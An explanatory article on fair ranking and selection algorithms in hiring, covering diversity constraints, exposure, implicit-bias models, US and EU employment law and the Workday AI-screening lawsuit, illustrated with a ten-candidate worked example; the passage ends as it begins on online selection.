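# Fair ranking and selection algorithms in search and hiring: how the constraints work and how they fail

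## How people are ranked, and what a fairness constraint adds

Fair ranking is a field of computer science that studies systems that rank people, such as job portals that list candidates for a vacancy, university admissions tools, and people search on professional networks. These systems score each person and sort by score. If one demographic group scores somewhat lower than another, sorting can push nearly all of the lower-scoring group below the point where readers stop, even when the gaps between individuals are small. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed rules to limit this effect. The most common kind sets a minimum number of places for each group, and an algorithm then looks for the best list that meets the minimum.

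### From a query to a ranked list

A search begins with a query, which may be a few keywords, a set of filters or the full text of a job advertisement. Recruiters for trades and other high-volume work long relied on Boolean keyword search (words joined by AND, OR and NOT), database filters and reading résumés by hand, according to *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026). Keyword search misses good candidates who describe the same skill in different words, so current systems add embeddings. A language model converts the query and each stored profile into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The angle between the query's vector and a profile's vector gives a first estimate of how well the person fits.

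*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole sequence. The first component turns the query into structured attributes. A retrieval stage then compares the query's embedding with an index of up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps the best 1,000. A small language model reads the query together with each of the top 250 documents and scores each pair more carefully. Business rules and policy checks come last.

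*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, finds that production systems still use keyword retrieval, hard filters and human review alongside newer methods. One reason is that embedding search alone cannot guarantee finding an exact licence or certificate, which matters in regulated trades. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can search more than 180,000 CVs by keyword and filter, and that since 2023 the system has first shown them recommendations from a model that reads the job advertisement and the CV together and predicts whether they match.

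The resulting score usually isn't a measure of ability, and much of the case for fairness constraints depends on this. Jobindex trained its recommender on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted. LinkedIn's retrieval stage combines semantic similarity with network proximity and profile popularity. Zhao and Wei warn that behavioural data of this sort mixes up whether a person was visible, whether someone liked the match, and whether the person was qualified.

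At Jobindex, recruiters view about 106 CVs per job on average and contact about 23, so most of the database goes unseen for any one vacancy. *Internet Advertising* (2012) recounts a 2005 eye-tracking study in which Thorsten Joachims and co-authors found that lower search results drew less attention and fewer clicks. LinkedIn's engineers saw the same effect in job search, where their click predictions improved markedly once the model accounted for where a result would appear. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a rational user as taking a high rank as evidence of relevance, so the person at the top benefits both from being seen and from being presumed good.

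### Ten candidates and five places

Suppose a query returns ten candidates, six men and four women, and the recruiter will interview five. The table lists them in order of score. The last column gives a common estimate of the attention each place receives, relative to the first.

| Place | Candidate | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | M2 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | M3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
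| 4 | M4 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 5 | M5 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 6 | W1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 7 | W2 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | W3 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 9 | M6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10 | W4 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The system orders candidates by *score*. The *top-k* is the k highest-placed people, and here k is five. Ranking by score alone puts five men in the top five, although women make up 40% of the pool. W1 misses the shortlist by 0.05. The *utility* of a selection is the sum of its members' scores. Here it is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 4.25, the highest that any five can reach. A *prefix* is the first k places of the list for any k, such as the first place alone, the first three or the first nine.

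The letters M and W stand for *group labels*, the demographic categories in the system's records. These labels can be wrong because many systems infer them. At Jobindex, about 41% of CVs had a gender that the person had reported, 36% had one that was inferred in the researchers' data, and the rest had none.

*Exposure* is the attention a place in the ranking is expected to receive. The table uses one convention, 1/log₂(i + 1) for place i. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich's survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on one definition of exposure, and that attention may fall geometrically instead. The fifth place gets 39% as much attention as the first under the logarithmic formula, but 6% if attention halves at each place.

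*NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), the standard measure of ranking quality, uses the same discount. It multiplies each score by the attention weight of its place, adds up the products over the first k places, and divides by the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect list gets 1. The result depends on which scores are treated as true. LinkedIn's team grades results with a larger language model that follows a written relevance policy, while many fairness studies use the scores that produced the list.

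If a rule requires at least two of the five to be women, the best selection becomes M1, M2, M3, W1 and W2. Utility drops from 4.25 to 4.05, a loss of about 5%, and NDCG over the five places is 0.968. M4 and M5 lose their interviews. Ranking differs in this way from yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan, on which most research on algorithmic fairness had concentrated. A lender can in principle approve one more applicant without refusing another, but a list has a limited number of places, so adding one person means removing someone else.

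### Where the minimum counts came from

*Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016; formally published in 2017) starts from the idea that high places are worth more than low ones, so a fair share of them matters more too. It compares the protected group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 and further places with its share of the whole list, and gives the early comparisons more weight. A later survey that Yang and Stoyanovich wrote with Zehlike credits it as the first formal treatment of fairness that takes rank into account. The paper mainly offers a way to measure a list's fairness, with only preliminary results on repairing an unfair list.

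Minimum and maximum counts, by contrast, tell an algorithm what to produce. In March 2018 Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish, in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*, put the problem in a very simple form. There are N candidates, each with a score and one group label, and K places. For each group i the operator sets a floor and a ceiling. The algorithm picks kᵢ people from each group so that the total score is as high as possible, subject to

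floorᵢ ≤ kᵢ ≤ ceilingᵢ for every group, and the kᵢ add up to K.

These constraints use counts because diversity is a property of a set of candidates, not of any one candidate. A system that scores people one at a time therefore can't guarantee a diverse result, so the guarantee has to be made when the set is selected. A floor, or minimum count, can express proportional representation (at least two women among five people selected from a pool that is 40% female) or mere presence (at least one person from every group). The algorithm applies the floor in the same way whichever goal it represents.

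A count over the whole shortlist has nothing to say about order, however. The list M1, M2, M3, W1, W2 satisfies the floor of two, but a recruiter who works down it and fills the job after three interviews will have met only men. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, had already dealt with this. Their paper is sometimes treated as an extension of the counts on selected sets, but they posted it in April 2017, almost a year before Stoyanovich and colleagues presented theirs. They let the operator set a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each group ℓ and for every prefix:

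Lₖℓ ≤ number of members of ℓ in the first k places ≤ Uₖℓ, for every k.

If the constraint requires one woman in the first three places as well as two in the first five, the best list becomes M1, M2, W1, M3, W2. It contains the same five people as before and its utility is still 4.05, but its NDCG falls from 0.968 to 0.964.

Celis and colleagues deliberately took the bounds as an input, reasoning that fairness can mean different things in different settings and that the person who runs the system should therefore supply the numbers. This makes the method widely applicable, but it provides no way to determine whether two women out of five is the right minimum.

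Celis and colleagues called these "fairness constraints". *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) used "diversity constraints" for counts on both sets and prefixes, and that usage has spread. "Representation constraints" means the same thing. Avoiding the word "fairness" makes some sense, because an operator may impose a floor to comply with anti-discrimination law, while a medical researcher may impose the identical floor to get a representative sample of patients. Zehlike and colleagues therefore treat this kind of diversity as a technical notion that can serve several ideas of fairness, and hold that fairness itself always depends on values and on the setting in which people use the system.

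### Groups and individuals

Yang and Stoyanovich distinguish two kinds of fairness. *Group fairness* (also called statistical parity) requires that the people who get the good outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people get similar treatment. A diversity constraint is a group rule, and in the pool of ten it conflicts with individual fairness because M4, who scored 0.80, loses a place to W2, who scored 0.65.

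Whether M4 has a legitimate complaint depends on whether the scores are accurate. If they are, the floor gives an interview to a weaker candidate, and the loss of 0.20 in utility is real. But suppose the system underrates every woman in the pool by 0.20, perhaps because it learned from the choices of past recruiters. Then W1's corrected score is 0.90 and W2's is 0.85, both ahead of M4, and the floor only restores the shortlist that accurate scores would have given. Any uniform underrating of women between 0.15 and 0.25 leads to the same five people. If it is below 0.05, no woman makes the shortlist even on corrected scores, and the floor can only be justified by something other than error, such as the value of a mixed workforce or a wish to make up for unequal chances earlier in life.

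Zehlike and colleagues present the two extreme assumptions under names that Sorelle Friedler and co-authors gave them. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements are sound, and "we are all equal" is the assumption that any difference between groups comes from faulty measurement. Nobody can observe true ability directly, so an operator is partly acting on a belief whether or not they set a floor.

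### Places and attention

A floor sets a minimum number of places for a group, but higher places receive more attention. In the list M1, M2, M3, W1, W2, women hold 40% of the places but, by the logarithmic formula, receive only 28% of the list's attention. Moving W1 up to third raises this to 30%. Reaching 40% would require placing women even higher or varying the order from one search to the next.

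Some researchers therefore constrain exposure directly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the approach to Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, who argued in 2018 for comparing attention rather than selection. Exposure can be added up, so a group that does badly in the first places can be compensated lower down or in a later list, which a floor on every prefix does not allow. Exposure can also serve individual fairness, by comparing two people instead of two groups. A floor is easier to explain to a recruiter and to check because it requires only a headcount, but a headcount is a crude guide to which candidates get attention.

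### Three points at which a system can be corrected

An operator who is unhappy with the list can change the data the model learns from, the model itself, or the list it produces. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

One way to make rankings fairer is to change the training data before a model learns from it. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the need for this with eight invented college applicants, six of whom are randomly chosen to train a model. Among those six, every man happens to rank above every woman. The model may learn that being male predicts success, and may then rank the two remaining applicants incorrectly, placing a man with a true score of 6 above a woman with a true score of 8. Better-balanced data would prevent this mistake, but it does not guarantee that any particular list will be fair.

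An in-processing method changes the model's training objective, usually by adding a penalty for unfair rankings to the penalty for inaccurate ones. This can produce a model that treats groups well on average. But as Zehlike and colleagues point out, the method accounts for fairness only during training, so it doesn't guarantee fair rankings of new candidates.

Re-ranking, the post-processing method, reorders the scored list until it meets the constraint, without changing the data or model. Floors and ceilings are normally applied this way, and in a pipeline like LinkedIn's the natural place for re-ranking is the last stage, beside the business rules. It guarantees that if the floor is two and two labelled women are available, two appear. It also works with any model, including one whose supplier will not disclose how it works. However, it needs a group label for each candidate at the moment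 of decision, and it visibly changes individual outcomes. Zehlike and colleagues warn that this may invite legal challenge in the United States, and cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern.

Re-ranking also cannot bring back candidates whom an earlier stage dropped. Liang and Cao (2026), in *Mira-Embeddings-V1*, tested a recruitment re-ranker on 300 real job descriptions, and even their improved version placed only 78% of the suitable candidates in the first 50. At LinkedIn, the careful scoring normally covers 250 results per query, but an average of 130 at peak load. If the retrieval stage forwarded only the six highest scorers from the pool of ten, just one woman would reach the re-ranker, and no reordering could meet a floor of two women.

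## Choosing the groups and the target shares

Before re-ranking, the operator has to set a *target share* for each group, meaning the proportion of places the group should have. The algorithm turns the share into floors. With a target share of 40%, the floor over the first k places is 0.4 × k, rounded down. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), who built the re-ranker in LinkedIn's recruiter search, note in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* that the shares can come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Their algorithms accept any of these, so the operator has to decide which groups to count, which population to count them in, and how closely a shortlist should match the count.

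### Which groups count

LinkedIn's deployed system uses gender alone. Its method requires every candidate to belong to exactly one group, so an operator who also wants to account for age must define a group for each combination of gender and age. Three gender values (male, female, and other or unknown) and three age bands make nine groups.

Finer groups have smaller target shares, and because the floors are rounded down to whole places, their first guaranteed places come later in the ranking. A group with a target share of 4% gets its first one at position 25, and a group with 3% at position 34. A recruiter who reads only the first 25 results may therefore see nobody from the 3% group, although the list satisfies every floor.

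Coarser groups avoid this, but using them assumes that everyone under one label faces the same disadvantage. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, doubt that Chinese, Indian and Filipino applicants face the same bias, and prefer to estimate the uncertainty in each person's evaluation. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also calls labels such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" arbitrary and overbroad, but uses this to argue against all racial preferences.

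### Whom to count

LinkedIn takes its target shares from the people who match the recruiter's search. If 60% of the matching profiles belong to women, the re-ranker aims for 60% women in the results. Geyik and colleagues connect this choice with *equal opportunity*, a fairness criterion from machine learning that requires qualified people from every group to have the same chance of a good outcome. Suppose Q candidates are qualified, q of them are women, and the list has k places. If women get the share q/Q, they fill k × q/Q places, so each of the q qualified women has a k/Q chance of appearing. This chance doesn't depend on q, so it is the same for men.

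If we use all N candidates instead of the Q qualified ones, the same algebra gives each candidate a k/N chance of being selected, whatever their qualifications. This is *demographic parity*, also called statistical parity. It makes sense as a target only if the operator believes that the groups are equally qualified or that differences in qualification should not count.

Geyik and colleagues say the rule roughly matches equal opportunity, but this depends heavily on their working definition of "qualified" as meeting the search criteria. If a recruiter demands ten years of unbroken employment, the filter removes many parents and carers before the algorithm computes any share, and the list still counts as equal opportunity. LinkedIn chose the rule partly because it is easy to explain. A recruiter who learns the gender balance of sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, sees the same balance in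 the search results.

All ten candidates in the pool match the query, so by LinkedIn's definition all ten are qualified, women's share is 40%, and the floor in five places is two. If the operator adds a pass mark of 0.55, only W4 drops out. Women are then three of nine, which gives them 1.67 of the five places, and rounding down cuts the floor to one. W4 would not have made the shortlist anyway, but her exclusion halves the guarantee for the other women. At a pass mark of 0.70, W1 is the only woman left and the floor falls to zero.

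Using a pass mark on the score to decide how many women are qualified is also circular if the operator set the floor because they suspect the scores underrate women.

The wider workforce is another possible baseline, and it avoids the circularity. It also includes people who never applied. This matters because, as Salem and colleagues point out, employers can target job advertisements unequally and some people do not apply where they expect bias. But past hiring partly shaped the present workforce, so where women were kept out of an occupation for decades, their target share will be small.

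### Proportional shares, equal shares and the four-fifths rule

The calculations so far give each group places in proportion to its numbers. An operator could instead give every group the same number of places. This makes little difference when two groups are similar in size. With 90 men, 10 women and 20 interview places, equal shares would select every woman, including the weakest, and one man in nine. Equal shares suit an operator who wants a mixed panel or team for its own sake and regards the make-up of the pool as an accident.

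The *four-fifths rule* is looser than proportionality. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 600 men and 400 women apply for 500 places, proportional shares would give women 200 places, but 174 would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The selection rate would then be 43.5% for women (174/400) and 54.3% for men (326/600), and 43.5% is just over 80% of 54.3%.

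Small shortlists leave no tolerance. With five places in the pool of ten, choosing one woman gives selection rates of 25% for women and 67% for men, which fails. Choosing three women gives 75% and 33%, which fails because the men's rate is too low. Only a shortlist with two women passes.

| Basis for the target | Women's share | Floor in five places | What the operator assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
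| All ten candidates | 40% | 2 | Anyone the query returned could do the job |
| Candidates scoring 0.60 or more | 37.5% | 1 | The score is a sound test of who can do the job |
| Candidates scoring 0.70 or more | 17% | 0 | The same, with a higher bar |
| An occupation with 20% women (invented) | 20% | 1 | The occupation's present make-up is a fair yardstick |
| Equal shares | 50% | 2 | The make-up of the pool should not matter |
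| Four-fifths rule | at least 35% | 2 | Rates may differ somewhat without unfairness |

Salem and colleagues cite a survey of companies that sell hiring assessments, which found that the vendors' only specific public claim about bias was that their products met the four-fifths rule. The rule was designed to alert investigators to possible discrimination when they review a completed selection, and the law sets no exact threshold for unlawful disparity. Salem and colleagues object to using the rule as a target in advance because it ignores the quality of the people selected and does not correct errors in their scores. The same objection applies to any target based on counts, and answering it requires first identifying what is wrong with the scores.

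### When a floor raises the true total

If the scores are accurate, a floor of two women in five lowers the total from 4.25 to 4.05. Suppose instead that the system records every woman at 0.8 of her true score, so that W1's true score is 0.875 and W2's is 0.8125. Without the floor, a recruiter who follows the recorded scores still picks five men, with a true total of 4.25. With the floor, the recruiter picks M1, M2, M3, W1 and W2, the five best people in the pool, with a true total of 4.39. The recruiter doesn't need to know the 0.8 figure to make this selection.

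Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan turned this idea into a general model in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) to analyse the Rooney Rule, the National Football League's requirement that teams interview at least one minority candidate for a head coach's job. In the model, a committee picks a fixed number of finalists. Every candidate's true potential comes from the same distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest. The committee sees the potential of one group correctly but divides the potential of the other by a factor β greater than 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when requiring the committee to include one finalist from the underrated group raises the finalists' total true potential.

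The requirement changes the outcome only if the committee would have picked nobody from the underrated group. Suppose that group is women, and let y be the potential of the last man the committee would have picked. The best woman's recorded potential is then below y, so her true potential is below β × y. Replacing the man with her gains value if her true potential is between y and β × y, and loses value if it is below y. The rule raises the expected value of the selection if her potential, averaged over both possibilities, exceeds y. A larger β widens the range in which the swap gains value, and having more women among the applicants makes it more likely that the best of them is in that range. If β is 1, the range is empty, so the rule can only lower the value of the selection.

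Salem and colleagues trace the assumption of a constant factor to Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, who examined applications for Swedish medical research fellowships in the 1990s and found that a woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same competence rating. Their study is evidence that bias on this scale has occurred, but it covers human reviewers at one funding body, so an operator can learn little from it about the bias in a particular hiring model.

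Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) extended the model to ranked lists in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. They proved that if both groups' true scores come from the same distribution, simple floors on the prefixes recover almost all the value lost to bias. In the pool, with floors of one woman in the first three places and two in the first five, the best list was M1, M2, W1, M3, W2. If women's recorded scores are 0.8 of their true scores, this list is in order of true score.

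The floor works because bias by a constant factor doesn't change the order within each group. The scores still correctly rank W1 above W2, but they can't be used to compare W1 with M4. The floor replaces that comparison with an assumption about how many women belong near the top.

### When the argument fails

A floor that is too high for the size of the bias does harm. The table gives the true total of the five people selected, for different levels of bias and different floors.

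| Women's recorded score as a fraction of the true score | No floor | Floor of 1 | Floor of 2 | Floor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no bias) | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 3.80 |
| 0.9 | 4.25 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
| 0.8 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.29 |
| 0.7 | 4.25 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 4.64 |

A floor of two improves the selection only when the system records women at less than about 87% of their true scores. At 90% it makes the selection slightly worse, and a floor of one would be better. Nobody can look up which row applies, and employers learn least about the people they did not hire, as Salem and colleagues observe. The operator therefore has to justify the assumed fraction with indirect evidence.

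A floor works even less well when bias affects only some members of a group. Suppose the system rates W1 and W2 correctly but penalises W3 for a gap in her employment history, giving her 0.60 when her true score is 0.90. A floor of two women selects W1 and W2, who have the highest recorded scores in the group. The true total falls to 4.05, and W3, the only person the system underrated, is still not selected. Correcting her score would have produced a total of 4.40. Salem and colleagues make a related criticism of the Kleinberg and Raghavan model, which treats all members of a group as equally underrated and so cannot represent, for example, a difference in family income between two Latina applicants. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi allow for heavier bias against people in several disadvantaged groups at once, but still assume that everyone in the same combination of groups faces the same amount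 of bias.

Groups may also differ in how noisy their scores are, even if neither group's scores are too low on average. Suppose ability has the same spread among men and women (mean 0, variance 1), men's scores are exact, and women's scores contain random error of variance 1, perhaps because their profiles are shorter. A man who scores 2 has an ability of 2, but a woman who scores 2 has an expected ability of only 1, because half of the variance in women's scores is random error. Raw scores therefore put too many women in the very top places, and a floor for women would have no effect.

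Many prediction models do the opposite and pull their estimates towards the average when they have little information about someone. Such a model would report the woman's score as 1, and few women would reach the top of the list. That score is the best available estimate of her ability, although from outside it looks just like bias, and a floor that puts her ahead of a man on 1.5 loses 0.5 on average. Here the operator does better to gather more information about her. For raw scores, Vitalii Emelianov and co-authors proved in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) that selecting the same fraction of each group always raises the true total. When places are few, however, the gain comes from moving places away from the group with the noisier scores.

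Justifying a minimum share for a group on grounds of accuracy requires evidence that the system underrates the group as a whole, and by roughly how much. In the United States, employers also need evidence for legal reasons.

### US law on floors and cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate against an individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance, so an employer cannot defend a quota by claiming that Title VII required it. A 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, by group.

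A floor doesn't change any scores, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of separate cut-offs for each group. In the pool of ten, a woman who scored 0.65 is invited while a man who scored 0.80 is not. It is unsettled whether a search system's match score counts as an employment-related test, and a cautious operator would assume that it might.

The Supreme Court has nonetheless allowed some voluntary preferences. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which both still stand, it upheld plans that addressed marked imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. The agency in *Johnson* had promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, a much narrower gap than the one between W2 and M4.

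*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer may do after it has seen test results. New Haven said it scrapped its firefighters' exam results because it feared a lawsuit from the candidates who had done worse. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would lose that lawsuit, and the city had none. Employers may still consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A re-ranker fits poorly with this distinction because it acts after the scores exist and separately for each search. Changing the scoring model beforehand looks safer under *Ricci*.

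Salem and colleagues propose a compromise called *banding*, in which the employer treats scores as tied when they differ by less than the margin of error. If a difference of 0.10 falls within that margin, then M5, W1 and W2 are tied for the last place, and choosing W1 over M5 does not override a real difference in merit. W2 and M4 are 0.15 apart and are not tied, so banding supports a floor of one woman here but not two. An employer that always broke ties in favour of women would still be making a decision based on sex.

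### US federal policy since 2025

US law prohibits intentional discrimination and also recognises *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must identify the practice that causes the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

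Employers have long felt pressure both to reduce racial disparities and to avoid discriminating by race when they do so. Salem and colleagues recall that the Labor Department questioned Microsoft's plan to double its number of Black managers, because it feared the plan discriminated by race, at about the time Microsoft agreed to pay $3 million over hiring disparities that had disadvantaged Asian applicants.

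Since 2025 the federal government has mostly moved against affirmative action and disparate-impact enforcement. In January of that year President Trump revoked the order that had required federal contractors to keep affirmative action plans, and in April he told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they press employers to decide by race. In the office's view, a neutral job requirement is presumptively lawful, statistics are useful mainly as evidence of intent, and a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an operator who reweights training data to raise one racial group's results would risk liability, even without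 setting a floor for that group's share.

The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM, a professional association for human resources managers, that it was a significant shift in the federal government's position but did not change the statute. Littler, a law firm, advises that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law.

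The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission does not reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*. But according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

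The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that no final rule had yet appeared. The proposal has since reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the official standard for validating a hiring test but leave the statute's disparate-impact provisions in place.

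In December 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to end the reports in which companies had counted their workers by race and sex since the 1960s (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). Those counts were an obvious source for a workforce baseline. Some states are filling the gap. Colorado, for example, will require employers to report in the old federal format from July 2027, regardless of federal policy.

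### European rules on preference and on group data

EU law allows more positive action, but not automatic preference. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages to the under-represented sex. In *Kalanke* (1995) the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the rule let employers consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it refused to let a state prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate over a better-qualified one.

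In *Badeck* (2000) the Court accepted a guarantee of interviews for qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. Under these judgments, which still apply, a minimum share of a shortlist is legally safer than a minimum share of the jobs, as long as everyone on the shortlist meets the requirements of the post.

Data protection law covers the group labels used to apply a floor. The General Data Protection Regulation places extra restrictions on data about ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other categories, but not on data about sex. A floor for women therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, while a floor by ethnicity also needs a specific exception.

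Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created one such exception. Providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article is part of the rules on training and testing data, so it offers clearer support for auditing a model than for looking up each candidate's ethnicity whenever a recruiter runs a search.

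The Act set the duties on recruitment systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deferring them to as late as December 2027 and extending the permission in Article 10(5) to other AI systems. An operator therefore needs to check which date applies before relying on that permission.

### Mobley v. Workday

A company can also be sued over a system that does nothing about group differences. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and been rejected every time. BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) adds that some rejections arrived within hours, and that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs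 say could have revealed his race. They allege that Workday trained its tools on its customers' existing workforces and so reproduced old biases. Workday denies this.

Judge Rita Lin, in federal court in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to decisions about jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. A floor could not repair the same kind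 of error for W3. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that its three disputed features came from two companies and work differently for each customer, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that the software scored them.

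Workday also says that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so most applications fail with or without the features. A useful test would compare each group's selection rates at employers with and without the features. The data in the case does not include applicants' ages, and Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation.

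Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications, not protected traits. But checking such a tool for disparities requires group labels. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion may not help Workday against the largest group of plaintiffs, because it expressly does not address disparate-impact claims over age. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

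## Selecting a shortlist under minimum and maximum counts

Once the target shares are set, choosing the shortlist is an optimisation problem. The algorithm picks exactly K of N candidates to maximise utility while keeping the number from each group between its minimum and maximum.

A shortlist of K people can satisfy the bounds only if every group has enough members to meet its floor, the floors add up to no more than K, and the ceilings add up to at least K once each is capped at the size of its group. Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest multiplying each target share by K, then rounding down for the floor and up for the ceiling. In the pool of ten, this gives exactly three men and two women for five places. If W4 withdraws, the bounds loosen to three or four men and one or two women.

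With two groups, a maximum for one sets a minimum for the other, so allowing at most three men on a shortlist of five means including at least two women. With more than two groups, minimums and maximums have different effects, because a maximum for one group doesn't determine which other groups get the remaining places.

### The exact method

When all the candidates are available at once, a simple procedure finds the best selection. It first takes each group's highest scorers until the group reaches its floor. It then fills the *slack*, the K minus the sum of the floors places left over, with the highest remaining scorers, skipping any group that has reached its ceiling.

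The algorithm by Stoyanovich and colleagues does both steps in a single pass down the list sorted by score. It accepts a candidate if their group is below its floor, or if the group is below its ceiling and slack remains, in which case the slack drops by one. With bounds of three men and two women, it accepts M1, M2 and M3, passes over M4 and M5, accepts W1 and W2, and stops after reading seven names, for a utility of 4.05. If W4 withdraws and the bounds loosen, M4 takes the one slack place and W1 is the only woman selected, for a utility of 4.20. The women's ceiling would have allowed W2 as well, but slack goes to whoever scores highest, so a lower-scoring group should expect little more than its floor.

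The paper states without proof that this method is optimal, but the argument is short. If a rival selection meets the bounds but includes someone while leaving out a higher scorer from the same group, swapping the two raises the total and changes no counts. So we can assume that the rival, like the method, takes the top members of each group, and differs only in how many it takes from each. Suppose it takes more men and fewer women than the method does. Let x be the best woman it leaves out and y the weakest man it includes. The method gave x a slack place when the men were still below their ceiling, so it could have taken y instead. Therefore x scores at least as high as y, and replacing y with x doesn't lower the rival's total. The replacement also breaks no bound and brings the rival one step closer to the method's selection. Repeating it turns the rival into that selection without ever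 lowering the total, so the rival's total can't be higher than the method's.

The proof requires each person to belong to exactly one group. When groups overlap, swapping a member of one group for a member of another can push a third group's count below its minimum or above its maximum.

How much the bounds reduce the shortlist's total score depends on the gap between the groups' average scores. Stoyanovich and colleagues generated 10,000 candidates in two equal groups, with normally distributed scores and the same spread in each, and required equal numbers from both. This requirement reduced the total score by a larger share when the group averages were 0.5 apart than when they were 0.1 apart.

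### Candidates who arrive one at a time

An employer who hires as applications come in cannot rank all the candidates first, and a strong candidate may take another job while waiting. Mathematicians have studied an extreme version of this problem since the 1950s, called the *secretary problem*. A known number of candidates arrive in random order. The employer learns each one's quality on arrival and must then accept or reject them for good, with the aim of hiring the single best one.

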